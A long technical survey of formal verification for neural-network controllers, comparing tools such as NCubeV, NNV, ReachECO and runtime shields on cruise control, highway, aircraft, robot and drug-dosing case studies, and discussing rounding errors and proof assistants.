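The advantage over direct encoding also appears in practice. Teuber and colleagues gave the cruise control query to six general solvers, with the 256-unit network written out as a formula. They tested the original network, which is unsafe, and a version trained further on its failures. The time limit was 12 hours.

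| Tool | Original network | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |
| dReal, cvc5, MathSAT | out of time | out of time |
| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
| NCubeV | unsafe, 87 s | safe, 124 s |

Teuber and colleagues also tried a technique from an earlier aircraft study, which replaces the polynomial conditions with boxes so that the solver only has to handle linear arithmetic. Z3 had still not finished with the original network after more than 50 hours. Removing the polynomials is not enough, because the solver still has to handle all 256 units at once.

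NCubeV's advantage comes from how Mosaic divides the work among components. Z3 fails on the full query but works well as one component of NCubeV. Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of solvers like Z3 partly to their limited use of graphics processors, but that cannot explain this comparison, since NCubeV ran on a laptop processor too.

The evidence comes from tests that NCubeV's developers ran on one system and two closely related networks. They did not pick the most favorable setting for every network, though. Finer linear bounds would have cut the search of the further-trained network from 124 seconds to 70.

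### Closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues also tested four closed-loop tools on the cruise control network, each in several configurations, using only 0.009 per cent of the states that NCubeV had covered. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned no verdict in any configuration. NNV took 711 seconds to prove that the car would stay safe for 0.1 seconds, which is one control decision. At that rate, proving safety for the same 0.1 seconds across the whole state space would take about three months.

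NCubeV's figure in this comparison is the 124 seconds from the table above, for a proof without a time limit. The proof excludes a small area close to contact, with gaps below 0.08, where the further-trained network is still unsafe.

Teuber and colleagues also tried to use NNV to get a proof for unlimited time, by showing that no single step leads out of the invariant region. NNV needs regions with straight edges, but the invariant region for cruise control has a curved edge, so they had to approximate it, and neither enlarging nor shrinking the region works.

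At a gap of 2.5, the edge of the region lies at a closing speed of about 22.4. If the approximation is larger than the region, it includes states such as a closing speed of 23, where the car needs 2.645 to brake and a crash is certain. Every network therefore fails the check.

If the approximation is smaller than the region, even perfect braking fails the check at the edge. Full braking keeps the margin constant, so a car that starts with no margin ends with none, in a state outside the smaller region. Teuber and colleagues therefore had to leave out a strip of starting states along the edge. In one configuration, the strip spanned 5 units of speed, so at a gap of 2.5 the check covered closing speeds only up to 17.4. The monitor condition requires braking harder than about 36 at that speed and the full 100 at the edge, so the strip contains the states in which the network has the least freedom.

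With this configuration, NNV "verified" the further-trained network for gaps between 2 and 3. It also "verified" the original network, although NCubeV had found real counterexamples. The result also isn't a proof by induction, because a car that starts inside the smaller region can be in the strip one step later, where the check has not covered the network's behavior.

### Is the comparison fair?

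As a contest of speed it is not, because the developers of these tools designed them for a different task. On that task, with a small set of starting states and a time limit, they can be very fast. In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, all four participating tools solved the cruise control problem, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. The car model there is more realistic than the one in the VerSAILLE study, with air drag and an acceleration that responds gradually to the controller, though the network has only 100 units. (One of the four, immrax, assumed that the controller reacts continuously.)

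Teuber and colleagues used the tools from the 2022 competition, and some have improved since. The 124 seconds also don't include the work of finding and proving an envelope, which closed-loop tools don't need. Closed-loop tools can also prove that a system reaches a goal, such as a quadrotor climbing to a given height and staying there, which the VerSAILLE check cannot show.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that closed-loop tools are a poor substitute when the guarantee has to cover the whole invariant region for unlimited time. The 2026 results also support this, because they show that these tools are sensitive to the size of the starting set and the number of decisions. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor from the prescribed starting set and succeeded only after each of six ranges was cut to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. For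 balancing a pole on a cart, where the network makes 500 decisions in 10 seconds, only CORA produced a proof, after reducing every starting range to 40 per cent of its width.

No tool has solved the spacecraft docking problem, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this failure to the safety condition, the only nonlinear one in the competition. It may not be the only cause, since CORA's reachable set also grew out of control over the 40 seconds.

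### Why local checks reach larger networks

By 2024, Teuber and colleagues had verified networks with up to 270 ReLU units, which they described as the frontier for properties that cover a network's full input range. Comparable work outside control had reached 100 units, and related proofs of unlimited-time safety had not exceeded 30. The highway study raised NCubeV's maximum to 512 units in 2025.

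These numbers look tiny next to those for image classifiers:

| Check | Weights and constants | Input values | States or images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | small changes to one image |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | small changes to one image |
| Highway driving, 512 units | more than 65,000 | 4 | invariant region within the range limits |
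| Collision avoidance, 270 units | more than 10,000 | 3 | invariant region within the range limits |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | whole bounded state space |

The first two rows and the last come from the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues. Checks of image classifiers usually concern *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to one image don't change its classification. In the vision transformer benchmark, each of the 3,072 colour values may move by 1/255 of its range in either direction. The resulting box contains about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible images.

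Few ReLU units can switch between on and off in such a small box, so the network is almost a single affine function there, however many weights it has.

A competition benchmark called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more units can switch, without changing the function the network computes. The same property then becomes harder to verify, which confirms that the difficulty comes from these switching units.

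Conversely, size alone does not rule out a global check. Another benchmark in the competition covers the entire input range of networks with up to 67 million weights. But these networks have only two inputs and a lattice structure in which many weights are zero, and the query is only whether the output can cross a given number.

Local checks can also time out. In tests with α,β-CROWN on six robustly trained image classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 local checks had not finished after 1,000 seconds. For one of the wider networks, 14 per cent of the checks had not finished.

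Very wide networks can also exhaust the memory of a graphics card. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested one with 262,144 units in a single hidden layer, and bound propagation used 27 gigabytes of memory. They halved this by dividing the calculation between two cards, but this method produced much looser bounds for deeper networks. A second method stores the weights in parts and assembles each layer only when it is used. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single card and reduced peak memory use by 34 to 39 per cent.

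More GPU memory helps with wide networks but does little for a global check of a controller, whose weights fit on any GPU. The problem is the number of input boxes that branch-and-bound has to check. Halving the range of every input turns one box into four if there are two inputs, but into 4,096 if there are twelve.

General verifiers are nevertheless moving towards the kind of query VerSAILLE produces. The 2026 competition included a cruise control benchmark with nonlinear conditions, available only in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. It has 50 queries, with about 100 seconds allowed for each. α,β-CROWN received the maximum score in the part of the competition that contains this benchmark, so no tool solved more of its queries. Ladner and colleagues have not yet published a description of the network or the conditions, so the result can't be compared with NCubeV's times.

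### Cameras and many sensors

A controller that steers by camera is hard to check for two reasons. First, even a small colour image of 96 by 96 pixels gives the network 27,648 inputs, far more than in any of the global checks above. Second, the monitor condition is about distances and speeds, but the network receives pixels. The query would need a formula for which images can occur at a given distance, and nobody can write one for a real road.

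One way to avoid both problems is to replace the camera with a second network that generates images. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form one network with about 200,000 weights but only four inputs. The verifier then checks, region by region, whether this network stays close to a simple linear rule, which can replace the network in further analysis. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it may not apply if a real camera captures something else, such as glare on a wet taxiway.

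Another approach is to train networks that are easier to verify. The closed-loop competition has a navigation task with two controllers, each with two layers of 64 units. One was trained in the standard way and the other with a method that works with whole sets of inputs. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second. So an engineer may gain more by changing the training than by removing units, at least when the number of inputs is small.

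Neither approach is enough for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, because their controllers contain a large pretrained model. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides the controller into a large model and a small safety module, and the verifier examines only the safety module. The large model processes the camera image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The safety module, which has two layers of 32 units, combines this list with simple sensor readings, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action.

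The safety condition has to hold for every list that the large model could send, so the proof needs no assumptions about the large model. If the scanner reports a wall directly ahead, for example, the module must not drive forward, whatever list it receives. The drawback is that the numbers in the list count as extra inputs. In the experiments, the list contained between 12 and 128 numbers, in addition to 2 to 11 sensor readings.

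Corsi and colleagues gave up the exact search because there were so many inputs. Their verifier uses sampling and certifies only part of the input space, between 79 and 99 per cent in the simulated tasks, in 23 seconds to 55 minutes. At most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume is unsafe, with 99.99 per cent confidence. This guarantee is too weak for the VerSAILLE theorem, which requires that there be no counterexamples. The conditions Corsi and colleagues check also restrict single actions and do not come from a proof about the robot's motion. A monitor condition could replace them if the sensors measure every quantity in it.

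Some hazards never appear in such sensor readings. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. A laser scanner cannot tell a glass from other objects, so only the large model could recognise the danger, and the verifier does not examine that model.

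## What to do with the regions where the network fails

Both highway networks, the airship network and six of the eight aircraft networks failed the check. In each case, the engineer has a network that works most of the time and, after a full search, a list of all the regions where it may fail. The engineer can then train the network further, keep a guard on its actions, or overwrite the actions that fail, but not all of these options produce a network that can run without a guard.

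### Retraining from the counterexamples

Further training worked most clearly on the larger cruise control network, which was unsafe on about 3 per cent of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues started about 13 per cent of the new training runs inside the counterexample regions that NCubeV had listed. After two rounds of this, the network was unsafe only at gaps below 0.08 with a relative velocity between −2 and 0.1.

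That area is about four millionths of the searched box, and full braking is safe throughout it. At a closing speed of 2 the braking distance is 0.02, so a car with a gap of 0.08 stops with a gap of 0.06 remaining. Before each decision, the software compares the gap and the velocity with fixed limits, brakes fully if both are within them, and otherwise uses the network's output. Within the invariant region, every action of this combined controller satisfies the monitor condition. The VerSAILLE theorem therefore applies, and its guarantee has no time limit as long as the car stays in the checked range.

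Improved training did not achieve this on the highway, where the network trained with sudden braking still had 11,059 counterexample regions. The two procedures differ, though, because Prebet and colleagues trained a new, smaller network and started most of its runs somewhere in the invariant region, not specifically where the earlier network had failed. If unsafe states are rare, such runs seldom start in them. The highway network also has up to ten varying inputs, while the cruise control network has two. Prebet and colleagues do not report training further from the 11,059 regions, so it is unclear whether that would have worked.

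*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) points out a more general drawback of retraining. Retraining changes weights that affect many inputs, so removing one failure can create another elsewhere, and nothing guarantees that the cycle of searching and training ever ends. The cycle did end in the paper's cruise control experiments, which alternated NCubeV with further training on five ReLU networks and mixed the failures with safe decisions of the original network to limit side effects. All five networks passed, after half an hour on average, but the action changed on 48 per cent of inputs.

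The verifier's list of counterexamples seems to matter. Kresse and colleagues also tried STLGym, which trains a network to satisfy a written safety requirement, without giving it any counterexamples. After 200,000 more training steps, every network still had collisions, even in tests.

### Guarding every action

The engineer can also leave the failed network as it is and check each action at runtime. Prebet and colleagues tested this on the highway network trained in ordinary traffic. Each of the 1,000 runs began inside the invariant region, the car in front made an emergency stop, and the network's car had only its weaker guaranteed brakes:

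| Controller | Runs with a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with overriding (VeriPhy) | 0% | 16.47 |
| Network with restricted choice (Justified Speculative Control) | 0% | 16.47 |

When the monitor rejects an action, overriding always replaces it with braking, while restricting the choice uses the network's next-ranked safe action, which may be idling. The car idled in 6.3 per cent of time steps under the restricted choice and never under overriding. Since overriding does not change allowed actions, idling was never the network's first choice in a state where it was safe.

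The additional idling did not raise the reward, perhaps because a gentler response gains little when the car in front is braking as hard as it can. In ordinary traffic, the restricted choice also matched the best reward, again without a crash.

The assurance that a guarded car will not crash comes from the dL proof, not the 1,000 runs, and applies only while the road behaves like the model. The simulator often deviated from the model. Justified Speculative Control normally stops restricting the network when an observation contradicts the model, which here would have switched the guard off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore tested only whether the state lies in the invariant region. They also had to change its speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

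### Guarding only where the proof is missing

Some guards need a lot of computation. In reinforcement learning, a guard that replaces unsafe actions is called a *shield*, and it may have to solve a logical problem at every step. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured the added computing time in a simple navigation task called Particle World. The shield enforced 1,000 formulas and multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40, although it changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

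The shield could not be left out either. The best five of more than 250 trained networks had no collisions in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

Their solution is to verify part of the input space in advance and run the shield only in the rest:

1. A sampling tool, ε-ProVe, splits the input space into boxes and provisionally marks a box as safe if none of the sampled points fails.
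2. The exact verifier Marabou checks every box marked as safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 per network, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe states, which costs time but not safety.
4. At runtime, the software looks up whether the current state lies in an unsafe box, and runs the shield only if it does.

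(A further step compresses the boxes into a single formula, but it made the lookup slightly slower, so the tests left it out.)

In Particle World, the shield was now active for 29 to 45 per cent of decisions, and the computing time was 13 to 22 times that of the unguarded network. The exact check took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network. In a second task, a robot navigated with local distance sensors. The shield was active between 1 and 62 per cent of the time, and the computing time fell from about 4.5 times that of the unguarded network to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact check in this task to save time, so the unguarded part of the input space has only a statistical guarantee.

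This approach would save little time with a monitor condition from ModelPlex, because evaluating a few polynomials is probably faster than searching a list of 14,917 polytopes to see whether the evaluation is needed. For a controller with such a monitor, partial certification is more useful for estimating, before deployment, how much the system will depend on its fallback.

This is also a motive behind *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, the June 2026 study in which a small safety module chooses the action for a large model. Corsi and colleagues certified most of the module's input space and guarded the rest:

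| Task | Certified share | Actions replaced | Violations, unguarded | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, pretrained model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the guard, no policy violated a safety rule in 100 test episodes.

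How often the guard steps in depends on how much time the robot spends in the uncertified part and how often it chooses badly there. The certified share does not predict this. Of the two indoor versions, the one with the larger certified share needed nine times as many replacements, and its success rate fell far more.

Corsi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of time the robot spends in uncertified states. The limit equals the uncertified volume multiplied by the highest density with which the robot visits any state. For the indoor robot with the custom model, the uncertified volume is 21 per cent, so the limit reaches 100 per cent and rules nothing out once the robot visits some states about five times as often as it would if it visited all states equally.

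The drop from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent is large for a guard that replaces about one action in ninety. But an indoor episode can last 500 steps, so a long one would contain five or six replacements. The guard picks a safe action, but not necessarily a useful one. If it turns the robot away from an obstacle and the network turns it straight back, the robot can run out of time before reaching the goal.

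On a physical robot, with a policy that had no overhead view of the room, the guarded version had no collisions in 18 episodes, while the unguarded version collided in 27.8 per cent. Both reached the goal 61.1 per cent of the time. With only 18 episodes, a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent would be consistent with having no collisions, at 95 per cent confidence. The certificate is based on sampling, so a small part of the certified space may be unsafe, and the guard is off there.

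### Building the interventions into the controller

Kresse and colleagues propose ReachECO, a repair method that determines before deployment where a guard would have to intervene. It builds those interventions into the controller and verifies the result, so the deployed system needs neither a guard nor a fallback controller.

The method requires a controller that divides the state space into finitely many cells and returns one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use *differentiable weightless controllers*, which are trained by gradient descent like other networks but run as circuits of small lookup tables. Because the action is constant within a cell, the verifier only has to enclose the plant's motion and does not have to approximate the network.

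ReachECO computes the reachable states forwards in time until it finds a possible violation, then searches backwards for an earlier decision that could have prevented it. Going back one step may not be enough. In the cruise control example, suppose the gap is 5 and closing at 25, and the controller holds its speed twice. The gap is 2.5 after 0.1 seconds and zero after 0.2, so changing only the second decision may not prevent the violation.

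ReachECO first tries to change the second decision. Full braking avoids a collision during that interval, so the forward calculation continues, but the gap is now 0.5 and closing at 15, and no third action can prevent a crash. The search returns to the second decision, looks for two safe steps in a row, and finds none. It then goes back to the first decision and looks for three, which full braking there provides.

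A proved envelope helps with repairing a controller as well as checking it, because this search is much shorter when the invariant region is known. The state after the first mistake, a gap of 2.5 closing at 25, lies outside the region, so the calculation detects the failure immediately and has to look back only one step. For starting gaps up to 30, verification and repair averaged 163 seconds without knowledge of the region, 29 seconds when ReachECO recorded the hopeless states it found along the way, and 3 seconds with the exact region.

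Different failures can require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver chooses one action per cell such that every failure has a safe continuation, keeping the actions close to the original ones where possible. If no such choice exists, ReachECO intervenes earlier. The repaired circuit adds a stored correction in the changed cells and behaves exactly as before in all others.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown". It finds a safe assignment if one exists among the actions it tries, the enclosures are tight enough to show that it is safe, and the constraint solver does not run out of time.

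The cruise control tests covered starting gaps up to 100 with the cars approaching each other. All times are averages over five controllers, except for REASSURE, which Kresse and colleagues ran only on the network of Teuber and colleagues:

| Method | Controller | Knows the region | Certified | Time | Inputs with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | circuit | yes | yes | 2 s | 8% |
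| ReachECO, trying only full braking | circuit | no | yes | 19 s | 13% |
| BBReach and retraining | circuit | yes | yes | 25 s | 97% |
| NCubeV and retraining | ReLU | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| NCubeV and REASSURE | ReLU | yes | not checked | 88 s | 1% |
| STLGym | ReLU | no | no | 47 s | 41% |

BBReach is a closed-loop verifier for controllers with cells. REASSURE adds a small patch network to a ReLU network for each faulty region. It changed the fewest actions, but NCubeV could not check the result because it does not support the patched architecture.

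ReachECO certified all five controllers for unlimited time because the reachable set eventually stopped growing. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. ReachECO's running times can't be compared fairly with NCubeV's, because ReachECO ran its reachability analysis on a graphics processor and worked on a kind of controller that is easier to verify. Retraining with NCubeV changed actions by the same average amount as ReachECO with the known region, but spread the changes over many more inputs.

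The other two benchmarks come from the closed-loop competition. One is a version of the spacecraft docking problem with a larger starting region and a requirement that the spacecraft stay safe until it docks. ReachECO certified three controllers for it in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes, another needed changes in five cells, and the third, which had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs, needed them in 3,309, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total. All three were newly trained circuits, so the competition's own docking network remains uncertified.

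In the remaining benchmark, a car has to pass two obstacles. The original controller was safe in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller was then proved safe. Simulated trips almost never visited some of these cells. They may contain real but rare failures, or the enclosure of the car's motion may have been too loose there.

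ReachECO cannot repair the ReLU networks that NCubeV checks, and it was tested on systems with few state variables. It also assumes that the controller runs at fixed intervals, whereas the cruise control proof in dL allows any interval up to T. For long-horizon problems without a known region, the backward search can require a great deal of computation.

### Checking a certificate a few seconds ahead

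All these responses require a completed search or a proved envelope. Sometimes the engineer has only a trained barrier function that is too large to verify as a whole. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes verifying it in small parts while the system runs.

At each observation, their monitor encloses all states that the system could reach within a short horizon, whatever the controller does within its known limits. It then checks the barrier conditions only where they matter for those states. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the check ends. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for the edge of the certified region, where the barrier function is zero. For a ReLU barrier, each linear piece along this edge gives a small set of linear inequalities. The monitor checks one piece,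 then the neighbouring pieces that differ in a single ReLU unit, and so on through the enclosure. If any piece fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

How far ahead the monitor has to look depends on how often it observes the system and how long the fail-safe needs. Suppose it observes the system every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 5 seconds. A check may take up to 0.1 seconds, and its result must remain valid for another 0.1 seconds until the next result is ready. Each check therefore has to look 5.2 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor then gives its warning in time if every check finishes before the next observation.

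The test case was a satellite approaching another in orbit, a system with six state variables. A conventional verifier proved two small barrier functions correct in 50 and 253 seconds, and found an error in a larger one with 16 layers of 16 units. For one with 8 layers of 16 units, it had produced no result after two hours. The monitor found violations in this 8-layer function. It needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well below the control interval of 0.1 seconds, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

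The number of violations the monitor finds depends on its horizon, or how far ahead it looks. For the faulty barrier function with 16 layers, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, not that the satellite is in imminent danger. A short horizon avoids many of these warnings but leaves the fail-safe less time to act.

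The resulting guarantee lasts only as long as the horizon, and the monitor has to renew it at every step. It also depends on a fail-safe that works from the system's current state, wherever that is. A proved envelope ensures that the fallback is safe everywhere in the invariant region, but an unverified barrier function does not. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may come too late for a satellite already close to the edge of its certified region.

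## From a proof about real numbers to a running system

A network that passes the check is safe indefinitely if it computes with exact real numbers, receives the true state and controls a plant that obeys the differential equations. The verifier's finding that no counterexample exists must also be correct. No real car meets these conditions exactly, because computers round numbers and sensors and brakes are slightly inaccurate. Researchers can now prove that a controller stays safe despite bounded rounding error, but not that the brakes work as modelled.

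### Rounding and imprecise brakes

Small errors matter when a network passes the check by a very small margin. The second toy network, v = −0.8·ReLU(p − 1), makes the car stand still at every position up to 1. If the actual velocity can differ from the exact result by up to 0.25, a car that should be standing at p = 0.1 may roll into the wall after 0.4 seconds.

Such an error can come from the motor or from the computer, which rounds the result of almost every operation. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can be sound for exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the floating-point network that actually runs. They also built networks whose harmful behaviour appears only after deployment.

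Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend VerSAILLE to errors of limited size. They treat each round of the loop as a game between the controller and a disturber:

1. The disturber changes the sensor readings, within a fixed limit.
2. The controller chooses an action.
3. The disturber changes the action by at most δ.
4. The plant runs for at most T seconds, and the disturber decides when it stops.

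The controller wins if the system stays safe forever. As a formula, the claim that it can always win is

init → [(distort readings; ctrlᵈ; distort action; plant)∗] safe

The small d gives the choices inside ctrl to the controller. Without it they would belong to the disturber, as in an ordinary dL safety claim, where even the worst allowed action has to be safe. (The logic of such games calls the players Demon and Angel. Here Demon is the controller and Angel the disturber, hence the paper's title.)

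An envelope is *robust* if the controller can win this game using only allowed actions. To prove this, it is enough to check one statement of real arithmetic: for every state in the invariant region and every distorted reading of it, the envelope allows some action that, however the disturber changes it, still satisfies the monitor condition in the true state. If the disturber can change nothing, this statement reduces to the earlier requirement that a usable envelope allow at least one action in every state.

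The toy car's envelope is robust because the car can drive away from the wall. If it could only stand still or drive towards the wall, the envelope would not be robust. Stopping earlier would not fix this, because every later round could bring the car a little closer.

For a concrete network, the network's output takes the place of the free choice. The toy car's condition becomes

p > 0 and −δ ≤ ε ≤ δ implies p + T(v + ε) > 0

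and the verifier treats the error ε as one more input. With T = 1 and δ = 0.25, the second toy network fails at every position up to 0.25. It passes if the engineer adds 0.3 to its output. Up to p = 1, the left-hand side is then at least p + 0.05, and beyond that it is at least 0.2p + 0.85.

The cruise control envelope was not robust. Near the edge of its region only full braking is safe, and the proof assumes the brakes deliver exactly that. Suppose the gap is 4.51 and closing at 30. Full braking at 100 leaves a gap of 2.01 after 0.1 seconds, just above the braking distance of 2. If the brakes deliver only 99, the gap is 2.005 but the braking distance is 2.02. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert therefore revised the envelope and proved the new version both safe and robust. In general, such an envelope has to keep some braking power in reserve. For a closing gap, if the region is based on a deceleration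 of only 98, a command of 99 that is off by 1 still provides enough braking.

It makes sense to test the envelope before the network, because no network can pass if the envelope is not robust. An engineer who skipped this test might repeatedly retrain a good network. The test can reject a robust envelope, because it checks states in the invariant region that the system may never reach. This cannot happen if trips can start anywhere in the region, as in cruise control.

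### Code that stays within the error limit

Verifying the rounded network directly is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete. The tools for it also work on strings of bits, which do not combine with polynomial conditions on real distances and speeds. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert instead keep the exact network in the proof and limit how far the deployed code can differ from it. If the code's output is always within δ of the exact output, the proof already covers rounding as one of the disturber's possible moves.

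The tool Daisy generates the code in *fixed-point arithmetic*, which stores each number as an integer with a fixed position for the binary point. With eight binary digits after the point, dropping the rest changes a number by at most 1/256. Daisy adds digits to every variable until it can guarantee the required accuracy, then removes digits from individual variables where the guarantee still holds.

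| Network | Allowed error δ | Check without errors | Check with errors | Code generation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 1.0 | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 1.53 h | 567 cycles |
| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.01 h | 579 cycles |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 25⁻³ | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 1.73 h | 655 cycles |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 25⁻³ | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 1.82 h | 656 cycles |

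All four networks passed. The running times are for a programmable chip. At 100 megahertz, 567 cycles take about 6 millionths of a second, which is fast enough for a controller that runs every 0.1 seconds.

Allowing for errors made the check take up to 4.6 times as long, probably because the conditions are logically more complex. For networks that choose between fixed actions, any rounding error can change which action scores highest when the top scores are nearly equal. The check therefore has to accept every action whose score is within 2δ of the highest, since one score may be too low by δ and the other too high by δ.

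The allowed error for the continuous cruise control network is 1 per cent of full braking, but Daisy needed numbers of up to 32 bits to guarantee it. The aircraft networks needed 42 bits when every variable had the same length. Daisy's guarantee must cover the worst case at every operation, so the real errors are probably much smaller. Adjusting the length of each variable separately saved only 2 to 6 per cent of the bits and hardly any running time. The savings were much larger for a small robot controller with a single formula, where the running time fell from 68 cycles to 30 with an allowed error of 0.25.

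The same δ has to cover both rounding errors and imprecise brakes. If the engineer sets Daisy's error target to all of δ, as with the target of 1.0 for cruise control, no allowance remains for the brakes. An engineer who expects the brakes to be off by 1 has to prove safety for a larger δ or have Daisy generate more accurate code.

### Trusting the verifier

Even for exact arithmetic, the result depends on the verifier being correct. NCubeV combines nnenum, Z3 and PicoSAT, and a bug in any of them could hide a counterexample. Errors could also arise in connecting the tools. Daggitt and colleagues note that the studies with NCubeV joined the network result to the dL proof with pen and paper. No program confirmed that the condition in the query was the one the theorem needs.

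A *proof assistant* can close part of this gap. It is a program in which people write mathematical proofs and the computer checks every step. KeYmaera X is a specialised example for dL. Daggitt and colleagues extended the specification language Vehicle so that it can pass verified properties to four general ones: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The safety claim then has two parts:

- The network has a property ψ.
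- Every function with the property ψ keeps the system safe.

A network verifier establishes the first part, and the proof assistant checks the second. The proof assistant never receives the weights, because earlier attempts to load trained networks into proof assistants ran into scaling problems. It represents the network only as an unspecified function and takes ψ as an assumption.

Proof assistants differ in how visible they make this assumption. In Rocq and Imandra it is an axiom, a statement that the program accepts without proof. Isabelle/HOL attaches it to a named context, so each theorem in that context explicitly depends on it, and somebody could supply the proof later. The versions for Agda and Rocq can also check a stored record of the verifier's result, which includes a fingerprint of the network file. This guards against the common mistake of replacing the network after retraining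 without verifying it again. The versions for Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not have this safeguard yet.

### A drug-dosing proof in Rocq

Vancomycert, the antibiotic case study by Sirman and colleagues, shows what such a proof contains. After a dose D, the model gives the drug concentration at time t as

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where V is the volume of blood, kₐ describes how fast the body absorbs the drug and kₑ how fast it eliminates it. The concentration peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). For kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, the peak is about 0.32·D/V, so the condition on the network from the first section becomes

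c + 0.32·D/V ≤ the safe limit

at every present concentration c. It is linear because the exponentials have disappeared into a constant.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and works by induction on the number of doses. When the patient takes a new dose, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall from c. The new dose adds at most its own peak. The total therefore stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

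The constant is usually irrational, so the query contains upper and lower bounds for the exponentials, and Rocq proves that these bounds are correct. The verifier Marabou also cannot handle strict inequalities, but a counterexample to "at most the limit" is a total "above the limit", which is a strict inequality. Sirman and colleagues therefore proved a slightly stronger property. Up to 99 per cent of the limit, the total must stay strictly below the limit. Above 99 per cent, the network must return a dose below a tiny threshold. Doses this small count as zero in the proof, so the device must treat them as zero too.

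| Part of the argument | Who or what vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The property keeps every patient in the model below the limit, for any number of doses | Rocq |
| The bounds on the exponentials | Rocq |
| The network has the property | Marabou, whose answer Rocq accepts as an axiom |
| The query and the Rocq assumption mean the same thing | the Vehicle compiler |
| The formula describes a real patient | nobody |
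| The deployed code computes what Marabou analysed | nobody |

The network has 193 ReLU units, and its inputs include the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Marabou checked temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees, so the guarantee does not cover a patient whose temperature rises above 40. Sirman and colleagues also did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, and a network that prescribed almost nothing would pass the same check.

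The most useful next step would be for the verifier to produce a *proof certificate*, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. Some network verifiers already produce certificates, and researchers have built a checker for Marabou's in Imandra. Vehicle does not use certificates yet, and it cannot yet bring the highway or aircraft results into a proof assistant. It now accepts polynomial conditions, but Daggitt and colleagues report that the solvers that handle these conditions do not yet support VNN-LIB 2.0, which Vehicle needs to call them.

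### Checking the plant while the system runs

No analysis of the network can show that the differential equations are right, so a system with a verified network still needs the plant monitor from the first section, also called the *model monitor*. ModelPlex derives its formula in the same way as the monitor condition, but starts from the plant instead of the controller and asks whether some run of the plant leads from the previous reading to the present one. For the toy car, with the clock starting at zero, this is

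⟨p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T⟩ (p = p⁺ and t = t⁺)

The velocity is constant between two decisions, so the differential equation has a simple solution and the formula reduces to

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T and p⁺ = p + vt⁺

With the second toy network, a car at p = 3 has velocity −1.6 and should be at 2.2 after half a second. If the sensor reports 1.9, no run of the model matches the reading, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm does not identify the cause, which could be wheel slip, a sloping road or a faulty sensor. In any of these cases, the safety proof no longer applies. The proof for the fallback controller uses the same equations, so it may not apply either.

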